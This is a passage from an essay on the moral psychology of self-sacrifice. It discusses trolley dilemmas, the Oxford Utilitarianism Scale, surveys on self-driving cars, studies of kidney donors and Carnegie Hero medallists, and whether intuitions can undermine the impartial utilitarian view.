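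Nobody was in danger, and this could have distorted the results in either direction. It is easy to drive off a virtual cliff, especially for young people who came to try the headset, and the drivers' average age was 24. But the car was moving at only 36 kilometres an hour, and some drivers said afterwards that this was too slow to kill anyone. If they expected the pedestrians to survive, hitting them was the better choice even on the impartial view.

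Buyers of self-driving cars might face this question. In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. People approved of these cars and wanted others to buy them, but would rather ride in cars that protected their passengers.

This looks hypocritical, but we would also expect it from anyone who wants to stay alive. Suppose a crash must kill either a car's passenger or two pedestrians, and you have a one in 10,000 chance of being the passenger and a two in 10,000 chance of being one of the pedestrians. Your risk of dying is one in 10,000 if every car sacrifices its passenger, two in 10,000 if every car protects its passenger, and zero if yours is the only car that protects its passenger. You could therefore support a law requiring every car to sacrifice its passenger,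 and buy a protective car in the meantime. The surveys show that people see the advantage of a shared rule, but not whether they think someone who refuses to die is acting wrongly.

### Harming others and giving up your own

On the impartial view, you must jump off the bridge for the same reason that you must push someone else off it. To find out whether ordinary people connect the two, Kahane, Everett and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017). People rate its nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

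Four of the statements measure instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for the greater good. One of these is that you may torture an innocent person if this is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. The other five measure impartial beneficence, or equal concern for everyone's welfare. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* quotes one of them, that somebody who can save a life in an emergency only by losing a leg "is morally required to make this sacrifice". Another is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed, since we need only one to be healthy.

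Kahane and colleagues found that the two parts, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm, were independent among the general public, so you can't predict whether someone thinks we owe strangers a kidney from whether they would accept torture. People with more empathy scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with more psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. Among moral philosophers, the two parts were closely linked, probably because philosophers who accept utilitarianism see that both follow from it.

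Being willing to push the man therefore does not make someone a utilitarian. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out that ordinary people and philosophers can reach the same verdict for different reasons. The LessWrong commenter who would push a stranger but not jump is probably not unusual.

The two parts of the scale may not be independent everywhere. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* (2026) used a Chinese version. The consistency of people's answers, on a measure that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.79 for impartial beneficence, 0.86 for instrumental harm and 0.89 for all nine statements together. If the two parts were unrelated, the combined figure should have been about 0.7. So people who agreed with one part apparently tended to agree with the other, though some may agree with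 whatever they read.

None of the nine statements is about giving up your life, but some of them have implications for it. Suppose that losing a leg is as bad for you as losing ten of your 40 years. If you must give up the leg to save a stranger's 40 years, your multiplier has to be below four, and with a fixed multiplier you would also have to die for four strangers. I doubt that many people who agree that you must give up the leg would go that far. Agreeing with the kidney statement commits them to much less. The patient gains about 40 times as much as the donor can expect to lose, so you could agree with it and still refuse to die for 39 strangers.

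A high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone is impartial, either. According to *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (2025), only one of the five impartial beneficence statements is about impartiality in the strict sense, and three are about duties to help. Someone could believe they have generous duties to strangers and still think they may put themselves first when it really matters.

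### People who gave a kidney

What people do is better evidence of how much they would give up than what they say, but few people make large sacrifices for strangers. In the United States, 473 people gave a kidney to a stranger in 2021. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 such donors with 58 similar people who hadn't donated. The donors scored 4.60 on impartial beneficence and the others 3.98, and a difference remained without the statement about kidneys. The two groups did not differ on instrumental harm.

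A score of 4 is neutral, so the average donor agreed only slightly with these demanding duties. Kravinsky, who thought it obscene to keep his second kidney, seems atypical. Most donors apparently think that what they did was good but are not sure that everyone else must do it.

Donors seldom describe working out what morality requires. In interviews they have called the decision "an instant no-brainer" and said that it felt natural and fast. But donors have to go through medical tests and wait for the operation, so even those who decided at once had plenty of time to change their minds, unlike someone who jumps into a river to rescue someone.

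Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, studied 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger, 119 effective altruists and 176 people from the general population. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, often by giving to charity. Both groups of altruists scored higher on impartial beneficence than the general population, with effective altruists highest. But effective altruists were also much more willing to accept harm for the greater good, scoring about one standard deviation above the general population and further above the donors.

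Effective altruists resemble the moral philosophers, who tend to accept or reject both parts of utilitarianism together. The donors accept more self-sacrifice but not more harm to others. Effective altruists also valued heroism less than the donors did. Law and colleagues suggest that they care more about large-scale results than about individual sacrifice, which is close to Godwin's view that he could do more good by living for twenty years than by dying. Despite their concern for strangers, the donors cared as much about their friends and family as the general population did.

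The 2025 results support the earlier ones, but Amormino and Marsh worked on both studies, and some donors may have taken part in both. All the donors also answered after donating, and giving a kidney might have led them to think that people ought to give one. Amormino and colleagues think a lasting trait is a more likely explanation, because kidney donors also give blood, volunteer and share money with strangers more than other people do.

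### People who risked their lives

The Carnegie Hero Fund gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks to save people whose safety isn't their responsibility. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 (about 13 per cent) died in the attempt. On the impartial view, you must accept a 13 per cent risk of death to save one stranger for certain, but with a multiplier of 10 you may refuse. We can't conclude much about the medallists' own multipliers, though, because they couldn't have known the odds, and the commission may be more likely to hear about a rescue if somebody dies.

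For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected 51 published statements in which medallists described their decisions. Online volunteers rated each one from 1 (fast and intuitive) to 7 (slow and reasoned). The average was 2.61, compared with 6.23 for statements by people describing a decision they had thought through carefully. Christine Marty, a student who saved a 69-year-old woman from a car in a flash flood, said, "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it."

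Many rescuers have no time to think, so Rand and Epstein asked other volunteers to estimate how long each medallist could have waited. In 36 of the 51 cases the estimate was at least a minute, and medallists with more time did not describe slower decisions. Rand and Epstein suggest that helping usually benefits the helper in daily life, so it becomes a habit that people follow even when it could kill them.

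They also acknowledge the limits of this evidence. Only some medallists give interviews, and those who died can't. Journalists choose which remarks to print, and medallists may misremember what went through their minds. Some may also say they didn't stop to think out of modesty.

Other rescuers say they did stop to think. *Reducing the therapeutic vacuum* reports interviews with people who helped during terror attacks in Britain. One unarmed police officer ran towards the screaming "as you do as a copper", but others weighed up whether to go on or withdraw, and one phoned their father before going further into the danger zone. Police officers and medical staff have duties that the Carnegie medallists don't, which may have given some of them something to weigh.

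An instinct can also result from earlier choices. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* describes two men who confronted the attacker near London Bridge in 2019. One of them, Frost, said that while growing up in South Africa he had taught himself to override his fear when somebody else was in need. Hare's two-level view recommends this kind of habit.

Such accounts are awkward for Chappell's limit on willpower. If Marty really jumped in without a struggle, the limit wouldn't have excused her, so the rescue would have been her duty, though most people would call it optional.

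### What intuitions can prove

If most people believe that you may refuse to die for two strangers, a critic of the impartial view will count this against it. A defender can reply that we should first ask why people believe it. Caviola and Greene take the defender's approach in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*. They think psychology can't show that utilitarianism is true but can weaken arguments against it that rest on intuition.

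Their best example is the footbridge case. In one study, 31 per cent of people approved of pushing the man by hand, but 59 per cent approved of pressing a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. He dies in both cases, and for the same purpose. If part of our objection to pushing depends on whether we touch him, which hardly seems to matter morally, we should trust that objection less.

To make the same case against the permission to refuse, a defender of the impartial view would have to show that it also depends on something irrelevant. The likeliest candidate is our fear of death, since people might think refusing is permissible because they want to refuse. Guy Kahane's *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015) helps separate two possibilities. Self-interest may bias people without their noticing, so that they approve of an act only when it suits them. Or they may openly accept a principle that everyone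 is allowed to refuse great sacrifices.

If people accepted the permission not to sacrifice oneself out of self-interest, they should excuse themselves much more readily than they excuse others. Huebner and Hauser's results suggest only a small difference, since 38 per cent thought Jesse should die and 34 per cent thought they themselves should. This is some evidence that the permission rests on a principle, though it comes from a single questionnaire, and people may be lenient with Jesse because they can imagine being in his place.

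Evolution gave us a fear of death, but that doesn't show that the permission to put our own lives first is mistaken. Evolution presumably also explains why we think agony is bad, and a utilitarian needs that belief to be true. Greene argues that utilitarianism relies on reflection and only a few very general premises, such as that happiness is good. But reflection has to start from some premises, and people who put themselves first deny the premise that everybody's happiness matters equally.

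There is some evidence that reflection makes people more likely to approve of self-sacrifice. Caviola and Greene report that people who do well on trick questions, such as the one about the price of a bat and ball, are more likely to approve of sacrificing one person for several. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, argues that this also holds when the person sacrificed is oneself. Reflective people can be wrong about morality, but if they keep reaching a conclusion that goes against their own interests, that is a reason to take it seriously.

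People might do more good by believing they may refuse to sacrifice themselves, even if that belief is false. Greene accepts that ordinary moral intuitions are useful in practice. *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* replies that, for intuitions to play the practical role he wants, he must accept that people should not be guided by utilitarianism at all in some areas of life, as Sidgwick thought possible. But, as with Hare's gentler habits, the usefulness of believing that one may refuse wouldn't make the belief true.

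The surveys matter in different ways depending on what you think moral principles are. If there are moral facts, a common intuition is a kind of evidence about them, and we can ask whether the people who share it are reliable. Hooker and other philosophers who test theories against our convictions mean convictions that survive reflection, so they need not worry much about students' quick survey answers. But they also can't assume that the students would agree with them after reflecting. If Smart is right that moral principles express attitudes, there are no moral facts for the students to be wrong about, and he can learn from the surveys only how many people he has a chance of persuading.
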